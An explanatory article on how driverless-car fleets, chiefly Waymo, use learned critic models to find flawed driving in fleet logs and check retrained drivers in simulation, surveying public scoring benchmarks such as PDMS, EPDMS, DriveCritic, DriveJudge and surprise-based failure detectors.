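# How a learned critic finds flawed driving in fleet data and checks fixes in simulation

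## How a driverless fleet learns from its own driving

A driverless car records what its sensors detected, what its software planned and what the car then did. A company's engineers search the combined records of all its cars, called the fleet log, for driving they should improve, but the log is far too large for them to review in full. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars on the road in March 2026, and they drove over 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a similar figure of 50 million miles a quarter. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, they drive about 200,000 hours a week, and watching all of it once at normal speed would take 5,000 people working full time.

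Most of a fleet's driving is routine. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper that introduces a public dataset of difficult driving, searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for rare and hard situations, such as construction zones, animals or furniture in the road, and other cars cutting in. Hand-written rules and a language model that also handles images narrowed the logs to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out 70% of those miles, which left 0.03% of the original total. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would yield about 1,200 miles of hard driving.

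Hard situations are different from bad driving, though. A car may handle a construction zone well and then brake for no reason on an empty street. Finding that braking error requires evaluating the driving as well as the scene.

A critic is a learned model that judges the quality of driving. It works alongside a driver and a simulator. The driver, also called the policy, is the software that drives the car; Waymo's is called the Waymo Driver. The simulator generates artificial traffic for the driver to practise in. The fullest public account of how the three fit together is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025. A second post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, added some detail in August 2026. Waymo (2023) had already advertised a driver that learned from road events across the entire fleet, and the two later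 posts describe how this works.

### One event, from the road and back

Neither post contains a worked example, so this one is invented, based on a case Waymo mentions. A driverless car is on a freeway when another vehicle cuts across three lanes in front of it. The driverless car brakes late and hard. There is no collision, but the rider spills some coffee, and the trip continues. There is no crash report and perhaps no complaint, so the only record may be a few seconds in the log.

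The critic searches the driving logs and flags moments of flawed driving. The flaws can be of many kinds, and in August Waymo listed safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through a turn and how comfortable the braking feels. Waymo calls the driving it is looking for "suboptimal", which is best read as worse than some reasonable alternative in the same situation. A car that hesitates at an empty junction qualifies, as does one that nearly hits a cyclist. Riders and local residents also submit reports, and automatic labelling software sorts the events by kind.

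A flag identifies a mistake, but to retrain the driver, engineers also need an example of what it should have done. In this case, that might be slowing down a second earlier, as the other vehicle began its move. Waymo writes that it generates "improved, alternative behaviors" from flagged events and uses them as training data, but it does not explain how it generates them. Software might search for a better path, people might draw one, or Waymo might use both methods.

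Retraining on such examples produces a candidate fix, a changed driver meant to no longer have the fault. The changed driver may also have a new fault, such as braking for every car that drifts towards a lane line, so engineers test it in simulated versions of the event. Each run is called a rollout. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that responds to changed driving inputs, so engineers can replay a scene and see whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

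The critic then evaluates the rollouts, and Waymo says this second evaluation verifies the fix. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of such systems, made a criticism of synthetic data in general that applies here. He told Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" In this loop, one learned model finds the fault, another simulates the traffic, and a model of the first kind checks whether the fault is gone. Real driving provides some ground truth, but only once the new driver is on the road.

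Waymo releases the new driver to its cars only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The cars then produce new logs, which the critic searches for flawed driving.

People are still involved in the process. Waymo presents the critic as a way to free its engineers for the most complex cases, and its job advert for a *Program Manager, Software Quality Safety Operations* describes a quality-operations team whose work is "increasingly powered by AI". It is unclear how many of the critic's flags a person ever looks at.

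### The inner loop and the outer loop

The freeway story is an example of what Waymo calls its outer loop, in which logs from the road are used for training. Waymo also runs an inner loop entirely in simulation, where the driver practises through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

It goes like this. The simulator sets up a situation. The driver picks an action, the simulator works out how the scene changes in response, the driver picks again, and so on to the end of the rollout. Along the way the driver's actions earn rewards or penalties. Training then adjusts the driver so that choices which led to higher totals become more likely, and the whole thing repeats an enormous number of times. In symbols, the driver is a policy π that picks an action a for each situation s, and training looks for the π with the highest average, over many rollouts, of r(s₁, a₁)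 + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T), where r is the reward and T the last step. (This is the textbook form. Waymo has not published its own.)

What the system learns depends heavily on the reward, r. In chess, the rules determine r by defining who wins, but no rules score a freeway merge, so the critic has to. Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that reinforcement learning requires a judgment about what to reward, and that the critic provides it.

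Dolgov says that copying good human drivers gets a company surprisingly far, but only up to a point. Waymo researchers once trained a general image-and-text model to output driving paths instead of words, and found that it drove "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions. By his account, that was still orders of magnitude short of what a car with no human in it needs. One problem with imitation is that recordings of competent driving contain few of the positions that a learner's own small mistakes lead to, such as being half a metre too far left. Practice in a simulator puts the car in those positions often, and the reward favours better ways of recovering from them.

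The outer loop exists because a simulator can also leave things out. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised testing can reproduce the range of situations a car meets when it drives without a human driver. It says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data. Waymo benefits from this argument because it has so many driverless miles, but the argument is plausible, since people react to an empty driver's seat in ways that nobody would think to program.

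The critic therefore provides rewards in the inner loop, flags faults in the logs, and checks the fixes. This means that a critic evaluates a driver that was trained to score well with a critic. Waymo does not say whether it uses the same trained model for all three tasks or separate ones.

### Large teachers and small students

Waymo's driver, simulator and critic are all built from one foundation model, a large model that engineers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and allows quick reactions. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the sensible course is to turn around, even though the lane may be physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road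 users will do and propose paths for the car.

Besides its learned internal codes, which people cannot read directly, the model outputs structured facts, such as the positions of objects and lane edges. These facts help the critic because they let engineers verify at least part of its judgement. For example, software can use the positions of the car and a cyclist to compute the gap between them and check it against a limit.

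Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models, one for each role. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, reports that performance rises with the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing used at run time. But the teachers are too big to run in a car, and too big even to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud. So Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce what each teacher does, a process called distillation. The student driver model runs in the car, where a separate validation layer checks its planned paths.

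The critic is also split into a teacher and a student, though the posts give this little emphasis. The teacher critic analyses driving, produces the signals from which the student learns, and builds sets of test cases. The student critic reads the fleet logs. This first pass over the logs will miss whatever the student fails to learn from its teacher, and Waymo gives no figure for how much that is.

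NVIDIA, like Waymo, uses this design. It offers developers a single foundation model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that can serve as a teacher for the driver, an evaluation critic or a source of labelled data. Developers don't have to build a separate model for each role, but a driver and critic derived from the same model may share its errors.

### Recordings that respond and recordings that do not

The easiest way to test the candidate freeway fix, which brakes a second earlier, is to play the recording and score what the new driver plans to do. In this open-loop test, the recorded traffic does not respond to the plan. In the original event, a van behind the car stopped with room to spare. When the test car slows sooner, the van still follows its recorded path and the two overlap, so the test reports a collision that a real van driver would probably have avoided by braking. The test can also miss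 problems that a swerve into the next lane would cause, because the recorded traffic there does not brake or swerve in response.

In a closed-loop test, the driver's actions change what it meets next. The simulated van slows in response to brake lights, or slows too late, and the driver has to deal with the result. Waymo uses the three-lane cut-in to contrast this with open-loop replay, which it likens to stepping into a video. Reinforcement learning of the kind used in the inner loop needs closed-loop simulation because the driver has to learn the consequences of its actions. Open-loop tests are still used because they are easy to run and need no simulated traffic. Xu and colleagues propose an open-loop test that compares a planned path with paths that human experts have rated.

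Waymo wrote in August 2026 that its critic examines the "millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". The simulation figure could be weekly or a running total. The job advert mentioned above suggests it is a running total, because it gives "tens of billions" as the company's experience to date. Taking 10 billion as the minimum, a weekly figure would mean at least 2,500 simulated miles for every road mile, while a running total compared with 200 million road miles would mean about 50.

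### What Waymo has not published

Waymo claims that the critic, together with its calibrated driving data, lets it "precisely measure the Driver's quality in any scenario". It has not published the numbers an outsider would need to check this.

The most basic measures of a critic's accuracy are precision, the share of its flags that are real faults, and recall, the share of real faults that it flags. If a week's logs contain 1,000 real faults and the critic raises 2,000 flags, 800 of them correct, its precision is 40%, its recall is 80%, and it misses 200 faults. Waymo's critic may do far better than this, or worse. The company has not said how often the critic agrees with human raters who judge the same driving.

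It is also unclear exactly what the critic measures. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that its job is to find interesting events and "be opinionated" about good and bad behaviour. According to the abstract of a Waymo talk at the May 2026 Embedded Vision Summit, it measures performance against safety requirements. The August post adds smoothness and comfort. One model could do all of this, but Waymo would have to decide how much discomfort to accept for a little more safety, and it has not disclosed how it weighs the two.

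Outsiders would learn more about the loop from the share of candidate fixes that the critic or the safety review rejects than from any description of its stages. If nearly every fix passes, either the retraining is excellent or the check is weak, and outsiders can't tell which. The simulator is similarly hard to judge, because Waymo's claim that its world model is the most realistic to date rests on internal benchmarks, as Axios reported.

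Companies with competitors keep such things to themselves, and their reasons need not be sinister. But the posts are Waymo's description of itself, and they had a public purpose. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) noted that the December post followed several incidents in which pets had died. A spokesperson denied that the post was a response to bad press and said the company wanted to show the AI community how its technology differs from that of its competitors. Waymo does publish crash rates, but these reflect the combined effect of the driver, its safeguards and the roads it serves, so a fleet could have a very good crash rate even if its critic missed half the hard braking.

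## How driving quality is scored

A critic that trades some comfort for some safety has to score both. Researchers have published how public benchmarks do this, usually including the weights. A critic can learn to predict three main things. The first is the result of fixed rules, such as whether the car left the road. The second is the ratings that people give to particular paths in particular scenes. The third and most ambitious is a general judgement of driving that matches what people would say, even in scenes that no rule fits and nobody has rated. All the measurements in this section come from public research, and none describes the Waymo Critic.

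### Fixed rules

The simplest score for a planned path is its average distance from the path a human driver took in the same scene, measured at matching moments. This score, called the average displacement error, treats the human's path as the only right answer. A plan that passes a parked car half a metre wider than the human did scores worse than one that follows the human's path almost exactly but clips the car's mirror.

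NAVSIM, a public benchmark from 2024, instead scores a path by what would happen if the car followed it. Its scenes, about 103,000 for training and 12,000 for testing according to *Latent-WAM++* (2026), come from recordings of human driving. In each scene, the driver receives camera images, the car's speed and recent motion, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It returns a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves a simulated car along that path and applies a list of checks. In the benchmark's first version, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, in which other vehicles respond to the car by a simple rule. The driver still can't revise its plan during the four seconds.

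The first version's score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, which takes its name from a rule-based planner. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, write it out like this:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, TTC for time to collision, EP for ego progress ("ego" means the car under test) and C for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that leaves the road scores 0 however smooth it is. The formula averages the three terms in the bracket, so more progress can offset less comfort.

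The second version uses an extended score, the EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Term | What it checks | Possible values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplies |
| DAC | The car stays on drivable ground | 0, 1 | Multiplies |
| DDC | The car does not drive the wrong way | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplies |
| TLC | The car obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 | Multiplies |
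| EP | Distance covered along the route | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | No collision is imminent | 0, 1 | Weight 5 |
| LK | No long spell away from the lane centre | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| HC | The motion is smooth, given how the car was already moving | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| EC | Successive plans agree in acceleration and jerk | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |

Lane keeping and progress matter most for what follows. Lane keeping is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise (Song, Li and colleagues, *DriveCritic*, 2025). The check is off at intersections, where the marked centrelines may be unreliable (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed covers in the same scene, capped at 1.

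### A truck half blocking the lane

Suppose a stopped truck blocks half the lane. One plan stays in the lane and slows behind the truck, scoring 1 for lane keeping and 0.6 for progress. Another steers around the truck, scoring 0 for lane keeping and 0.9 for progress. Both plans get perfect scores on everything else.

Staying: (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 14 / 16 = 0.875

Nudging: (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 13.5 / 16 = 0.844

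So staying in the lane gets the higher score, even though most people would reject that plan. Nudging loses 2 points out of 16 for leaving the lane, and the extra progress adds back only 1.5. With these weights, a nudge scores higher only when it adds more than 0.4 to the progress score. The second version added the lane-keeping term to penalize drivers who wander out of their lanes, but it also penalizes drivers who leave them for a good reason. The older PDMS has no such term and ranks the two plans correctly, giving 0.958 for nudging and 0.833 for staying.

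Cao and colleagues anticipated this and built a filter into the official EPDMS, which ignores a penalty if the human driver in the recording also incurred it. *HMAD* (2025) specifies that where the human's sub-score is 0, the plan's sub-score becomes 1. If the human in the truck scene nudged, the nudging plan's score rises to 15.5/16, or 0.969, and it ranks first. If the human waited, perhaps for an oncoming bus, the filter has no effect and the ranking stays wrong. The filter also has no effect if the human slowed down out of courtesy and got 0.5 for progress, because it applies only when the human's sub-score is 0. The log of a driverless car contains no human path to compare with, so a critic that searches such logs would have to work without the filter.

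The filter also makes results harder to compare between papers. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports two kinds of EPDMS result, from before and after a fix to how the official leaderboard applied the filter.

Song and colleagues scored NAVSIM's human drivers, who were trained operators, with a version of the formula that leaves out the filter. The drivers averaged 0.92 out of 1 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. Based on the formula's weights, lost progress accounts for roughly 0.04 of the 0.10 shortfall on the test scenes, traffic lights for 0.03, and lane keeping for a little under 0.02. Some of the traffic-light loss may come from labeling mistakes, since Cao and colleagues give label noise as one reason for their filter.

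The mark for full progress comes from PDM-Closed, a planner that is not an especially good driver. In the PDMS results that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) collect in *Driving on Registers*, PDM-Closed scores 99.9 out of 100 for progress but only 89.1 overall, because it loses points for collisions, near misses and discomfort. Human drivers score 87.5 for progress and 94.8 overall. A person who drives more gently than PDM-Closed loses progress points for it, so a driver that scores above the human average isn't necessarily better than the humans.

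Xu and colleagues object that PDMS's checks need the position and future path of every relevant object, which nobody can supply in rare scenes such as a flock of birds on the road. They also point out that a car may need to drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, and PDMS gives it 0 for doing so.

Fixed scoring rules take little compute and give the same plan the same score every time. When a plan scores badly, an engineer can see which term lowered the score. PDMS also tracks closed-loop results much better than displacement error does, at least across the eight drivers that Wang and colleagues compared.

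### Ratings from people

Xu and colleagues used human raters for their dataset of difficult driving. A rater watches a 20-second clip and marks the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths the car could take from that moment. Software sorts these paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually shows the rater fewer than a dozen. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving.

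Each of the three starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Deductions add up, and the rater may take off more when several faults occur together.

The three rated paths then serve to grade any new plan. The resulting grade is called the Rater Feedback Score, and it depends on how close the plan comes to a rated path after three seconds and again after five. For one rated path at one of these moments, the score is

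s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the path's rating and d is the plan's distance from it, measured in units of an allowed tolerance. At three seconds the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise, and at five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. (These figures are for speeds of 11 metres a second and above. They shrink to half at walking pace.) The larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors counts as d. The method takes the best score over the three rated paths, averages the two moments, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

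If, after three seconds, a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at that point. If it is back within tolerance after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and its final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

This method handles the truck well. If a rater gave 10 to a path round it and 7 to one that waits behind it, a plan that goes round scores higher, regardless of the lane markings. The method also allows for more than one good answer in a scene. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between these scores and displacement error across 19 entries to the dataset's public leaderboard, so the method does not simply reproduce displacement error.

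The floor score of 4 is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either that the driving was terrible or that the raters scored no similar path. In one of the paper's examples, the plan turns right while all three rated paths turn left, and it gets a 4. A sensible path that resembled none of the three would also get a 4. The grading scheme also gives a path with a single safety fault 8 points, the same as a path with two needless brakes, and the paper treats any score of 6 or more as safe and feasible. Raters may well be stricter in practice, but the written scheme doesn't require them to be.

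The score also depends only on the car's planned positions at two moments. If two plans reach the same positions at those moments, they get the same score, even if one brakes hard and then speeds up again while the other drives smoothly.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by improving a simple driver in steps. Training it on hard scenes, giving it more cameras and letting it sample several answers raised the score from 7.14 to 7.39. The score therefore rises with changes that should help, but agreement with new human judgements would be stronger evidence. Other researchers have adopted the score anyway, and *VL-DPO* (2026) uses it as the main measure of how well a driver matches human preferences.

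The method works only in scenes that people have already rated. This is its biggest limit as a critic, because a fleet produces new, unrated scenes every second.

### Learning from pairs

To judge a new scene, a model has to generalise from examples of human judgement. Scores out of 10 are hard to learn from, because two raters who agree about a path may still give it different scores. Raters can more easily say which of two paths is better. Song and colleagues collected 5,730 such pairs from NAVSIM and trained a model called DriveCritic on them.

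Every pair consists of the path the human driver took and an alternative from a large fixed list. Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the human had a low score for lane keeping or progress, since they expected the rules to go wrong there. In 3,289 of the pairs, one path is better on lane keeping and the other on progress. Typically the human left the lane and made good progress, as in the truck scene, while the alternative stayed in the lane and scored at least 0.2 lower on progress. A model could get all of these right by always choosing the path that leaves the lane, so the researchers added mirror pairs, in which the human stayed in the lane and the alternative left it. In the other 2,441 pairs, both paths have perfect scores on everything except progress, and the human was slower.

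The paper's main author labelled the test pairs by hand and discarded those too ambiguous to call, which left 1,166. The author preferred the human's path in 608 of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs, or 91.7%, but in only 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs, or 60.4%. For the 4,564 training pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human's path was better in every lane-against-progress pair and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to label the rest. GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the progress-only test pairs. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 570 of the training labels, or 12%, are wrong by the author's standard.

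DriveCritic starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text. It receives a view from three front cameras, an overhead map with two paths drawn on it, the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and each path's scores for lane keeping and progress. It writes out some reasoning and then chooses one of the two paths.

In the first of two training stages, GPT-5 receives 1,100 pairs with the correct answers and writes an argument for each answer. The model learns to imitate these arguments. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers each training pair several times and earns a reward when it picks the labelled path and keeps to the required format. The model then becomes more likely to give answers that earn above the average reward for that pair. Both stages are needed. The untrained model agreed with the test labels 48.0% of the time. An early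 form of reinforcement learning on its own lowered this to 46.4%, imitation alone raised it to 64.5%, and the two together reached 76.0%.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with the test labels |
|---|---|
| Higher EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always the human's path (arithmetic from the label counts) | 78.2% |

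### What the 76% is worth

Much of the gap between 76.0% and 41.4% comes from how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. In the progress-only pairs, the faster path always has the higher EPDMS because nothing else differs, so EPDMS is right in the 199 pairs where the author preferred the faster path and wrong in the other 304. The missing filter also contributes to the gap. Where the human left the lane and made better progress, the official formula would cancel the lane-keeping penalty and rank the human's path first. The 41.4% is a fair measure of how the unfiltered rules do in cases chosen to expose their errors, but a poor guide to how often they go wrong in ordinary traffic.

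The last row of the table shows that a rule that always chose the human's path would have scored higher than DriveCritic, because that path won 912 of the 1,166 test pairs. Such a rule is useless as a critic, since a driverless car's log contains no human path. But its score raises the possibility that DriveCritic partly learned to recognise paths that look human instead of judging which path is better. The training labels encouraged this, because 58% of them named the human's path by assumption. Accuracy on the 254 test pairs that the human's path lost would help show whether this happened, but Song and colleagues do not report it separately.

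The DriveCritic paper acknowledges other weaknesses. One person supplied all the test labels, so there is no measure of how often two experts would agree. The model evaluates a single moment, so it can misjudge a changing traffic light. Swapping the order of the two paths barely changed DriveCritic's overall accuracy, but it changed the verdict on 18% of the pairs. An engineer using DriveCritic to compare an old driver with a candidate fix would therefore want to run each comparison in both orders.

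A model that compares pairs can rank one path above another, but it cannot identify a single stretch of driving as bad. To flag a fault in a log, it would need a second path to compare with the one the car took.

### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from an NVIDIA team that overlaps with the one behind DriveCritic, addresses this by giving each drive its own score. A model that handles images and text selects the rules that make sense in the scene, and ordinary software then computes the scores for those rules. In the truck scene, the model should switch off lane keeping. The average then covers only the remaining weights, and nudging scores 13.5/14, or 0.964. Staying in the lane scores 0.857 if lane keeping is off for that plan too and 0.875 if it is on, so nudging scores higher either way.

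The researchers searched a large collection of NVIDIA's recordings for human driving that the rules scored poorly, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators judged 84.7% of the resulting 33,577 two-second samples to be reasonable. The researchers used these answers to decide which rules to switch off. If annotators approved of driving that a rule scored poorly, the rule probably didn't apply. They trained the model on those decisions, then added reinforcement learning on pairs.

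How well each method separates good driving from bad is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50%. On 1,083 test samples, EPDMS reached 57.7% and DriveJudge 78.9%. A smaller version of DriveJudge reached 78.0%, while a model trained to give the score directly, without computing any rules, reached 68.7%. This last comparison suggests that computing the rules still helps. Models of this kind are poor at judging distances from images, while software can measure a gap exactly.

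Sun and colleagues also tested both systems on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 that they considered ambiguous. DriveJudge agreed with the label in 82.8% of the remaining 862, and DriveCritic in 76.3%. Both now beat displacement error, which here amounts to always choosing the human's path and scored 70.5%. But the label favoured the human in 608 of the remaining pairs, compared with 912 originally, so all 304 removed pairs seem to have been ones where it favoured the human. Many may well have been ambiguous, since Sun and colleagues describe cases where one path creeps forward and the other stands still. Removing only pairs that the human won would still lower the baseline that the models have to beat.

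Switching rules off also creates a risk that fixed rules don't have. If the model wrongly decides that a rule doesn't apply, the score leaves out a real fault. DriveJudge's instructions are to always treat the collision and time-to-collision checks as critical when other road users or obstacles are visible, but the model still decides whether they apply.

### Teaching a scorer to imitate the rules

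DriveCritic and DriveJudge both rely on rule scores, which require an exact record of where every road user was and where it went next. NAVSIM has such records, but a car on the road has only its sensors, which can't show what other road users will do next. Kirby and colleagues therefore trained a scorer to predict the rules' results from camera images. The training targets come from the rule-based calculation, which uses the full record and which the researchers call an oracle.

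The scorer is part of a driver called DrivoR. A vision model condenses the images from four cameras into 64 short codes, 16 for each camera. One part of the system uses these codes to propose 64 paths. A second part uses the same codes to predict six sub-scores for each path: collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress and comfort. DrivoR combines the six into one score per path and drives the path with the highest score.

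During training, the oracle computes the true sub-scores for all the proposed paths. For each path and each sub-score, the scorer's error is

−[g · log p + (1 − g) · log(1 − p)]

where g is the oracle's value and p is the scorer's prediction. If the oracle finds a collision (g = 0) and the scorer had put the chance of avoiding one at 0.9, the error is 2.3. If it had said 0.1, the error is only 0.1. Training adds up these errors with equal weight and adjusts the scorer to reduce the total.

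Kirby and colleagues found that DrivoR performs better when its scorer is separate from the part that proposes paths. With one shared network, it got a PDMS of 84.7 on their validation scenes. Separate networks raised this to 86.8. It reached 90.0 when the scorer received only the finished path, without the proposer's internal codes, and the scorer's errors no longer affected the proposer's training. Predicting six sub-scores also worked better than predicting the total directly, which gave 88.2. On the benchmark's test scenes, the best version of DrivoR scored 94.6, just below the human score of 94.8.

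Keeping the sub-scores separate also lets engineers reweight them to change the driver's behavior without retraining it. For NAVSIM's second version, which calls for more cautious driving, Kirby and colleagues raised the collision term to the 10th power. A predicted collision score of 0.95 then multiplies the rest of a path's score by 0.60 instead of 0.95. They chose the new weights using seven scenes that overlap with the test set, with the approval of the benchmark's creators.

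A scorer trained this way can learn only what its oracle checks. DrivoR's scorer has no output for traffic lights or lane keeping, because PDMS has no such terms, so running a red light does not lower a path's score if the path otherwise looks safe. Training it on the unfiltered EPDMS would have taught it to wait behind the truck. Its training scores include no human judgments, and a scorer that imitated the oracle perfectly would reproduce all the oracle's mistakes, including the false collisions that replayed traffic causes in NAVSIM's first version.

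The scorer can't imitate the oracle perfectly, because the oracle uses information about what happens next. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van two seconds into the path, the oracle marks the path as a collision, but the images show only the van. The scorer can at most learn that vans sometimes hide people and lower its prediction a little. Choosing the best of 64 predictions also tends to pick out paths that the scorer has overrated, and this problem grows when training optimizes the score more strongly. A critic that reads the fleet log afterwards has one advantage, since the log also contains the seconds in which the pedestrian appeared.

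## Finding flawed driving in fleet logs

A critic that analyzes logs has a record of how each scene ended, which the driver did not have when acting. Waymo does not describe how its critic finds faults in the logs. Published research and accounts of Tesla's data collection describe several methods, which use different parts of the log and miss different faults.

### Judging with hindsight

Suppose a car passes a parked van at 30 mph and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. With half a second to react and firm braking, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. At 20 mph it would have needed about 10 metres. A critic that sees the whole clip will probably flag the speed, but whether the flag is fair depends on what the driver could have known. Slowing down was the better choice if a camera had shown feet under the van. Without such a hint, the driver may have chosen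 sensibly and been unlucky.

Hindsight is most useful for finding perception errors. If an object the car labelled as a signpost starts walking two seconds later, the later frames prove the label wrong. Engineers can then check whether the earlier frames contained enough information to label it correctly.

A critic that judges by results also misses bad decisions that turned out well. If someone steps out on one pass in 10,000, the critic flags that pass and ignores the other 9,999, even though the car drove exactly the same way in all of them. To avoid both mistakes, a critic has to judge how the scene ended separately from whether the car could have made a better choice with the information it had. For the second judgement, the critic must either be kept from seeing the rest of the clip or use a record of what the driver expected.

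### Hard triggers and rule checks

The easiest way to flag driving is to set a threshold on something the car already measures, such as braking force or contact with an object. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European approval of its supervised driver-assistance system, counts automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration, and sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared or more. The system had 74–84% fewer emergency-braking events than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. But Tesla warns that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. People may also switch the system on when the driving is easy, so a count of hard events partly reflects driving conditions.

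Single clips have the same problem. Hard braking may be an excellent response to someone else's mistake. In the freeway example, where another vehicle cut across three lanes, a braking trigger would fire when the car braked, but the car's mistake came a second earlier, when it should have started slowing.

Triggers also miss any fault that occurs during smooth driving. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses after an August 2025 software release because the software determined that the cars were in the way of a priority vehicle and should move on. A car can do this without braking hard or touching anything. A takeover by a person at the wheel is another useful trigger, but a driverless car has nobody to take over.

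A rule check could catch the school bus case. The software applies rules, like those public benchmarks use to score plans, to the recorded positions of road users, the map and the state of any signals. It needs no simulation because the log already records what everyone did next.

Rules that ignore context raise many false alarms, as Sun and colleagues found with human driving. Rule checks can also miss a real fault, because the positions in the log come from the car's own perception. If the car never detected a cyclist, the cyclist isn't in the log, and a check on the gap between the car and cyclists finds nothing wrong.

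One remedy is to reprocess the raw sensor recordings with a better model. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* summarises a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described labelling footage offline with very large networks that would be too slow to run in a car. Human annotators and readings from the cars' older radar sensors helped with the labels.

### Surprise

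An automated driver predicts what nearby road users will do before it chooses a path. Software can later compare these predictions with what happened and flag the large errors.

The simplest version flags any movement to which the prediction model gave a low probability. But people often do unlikely things, and most are harmless. If a car ahead unexpectedly turns off the road, the prediction was wrong, but the way ahead is clearer.

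Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed flagging only the surprises that make things worse for the driver. Their prediction model generates, say, 100 possible futures for a nearby road user. For each one, software computes a cost, which rises as the other road user gets closer or a collision becomes more imminent. It then computes the cost of what really happened and sees where that ranks among the 100. With the predicted costs sorted from lowest to highest as c₁ to c_M, the detector raises a flag when

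c* ≥ c_(M−n)

where c* is the real cost and n sets how strict the test is. With M = 100 and n = 5, the real cost must be at least as high as the 95th of the predicted ones.

The researchers compared this detector with several others. One flags any situation in which other road users could cause a collision if they behaved as badly as possible. Another flags situations where the time to collision is short. The first test used 2,568 short stretches of driving from 260 scenarios in which other vehicles could react to the car. The researchers inspected plots of each stretch and labelled 3.5% as containing a prediction error relevant to the car. The second test used 3,890 stretches from ordinary logs of human drivers, none of whom had a collision.

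| What the detector looks for | Human driving flagged | False-alarm rate, labelled test | Share missed, labelled test | Precision, labelled test (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly surprise | 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on the setting | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Possible collision if others behave as badly as they can | 8.8% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Short time to collision | 17.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
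| Any unlikely movement | 58.5% | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The detector of unlikely movements flagged more than half of uneventful driving. Measuring the cost of a surprise cut that to about 5%, and two older statistical tests of whether costs were getting worse did about as well, at 5.4% and 5.8%. Some of the flagged moments were worth reviewing, such as one in which a pedestrian whom the model expected to stand still moved quickly towards the car at a crosswalk. But Farid and colleagues considered none of the human driving unsafe, so 5% is still a high rate of flags.

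The results on the labelled test somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers picked each detector's best threshold using the same data. When they fixed their own detector's threshold in advance at the worst-scoring 5% of predicted futures, it missed 13.9% of the labelled errors at its more sensitive setting. The best threshold was roughly the worst-scoring 35%, so some errors the labeller considered important were only mildly unexpected under the model's predictions.

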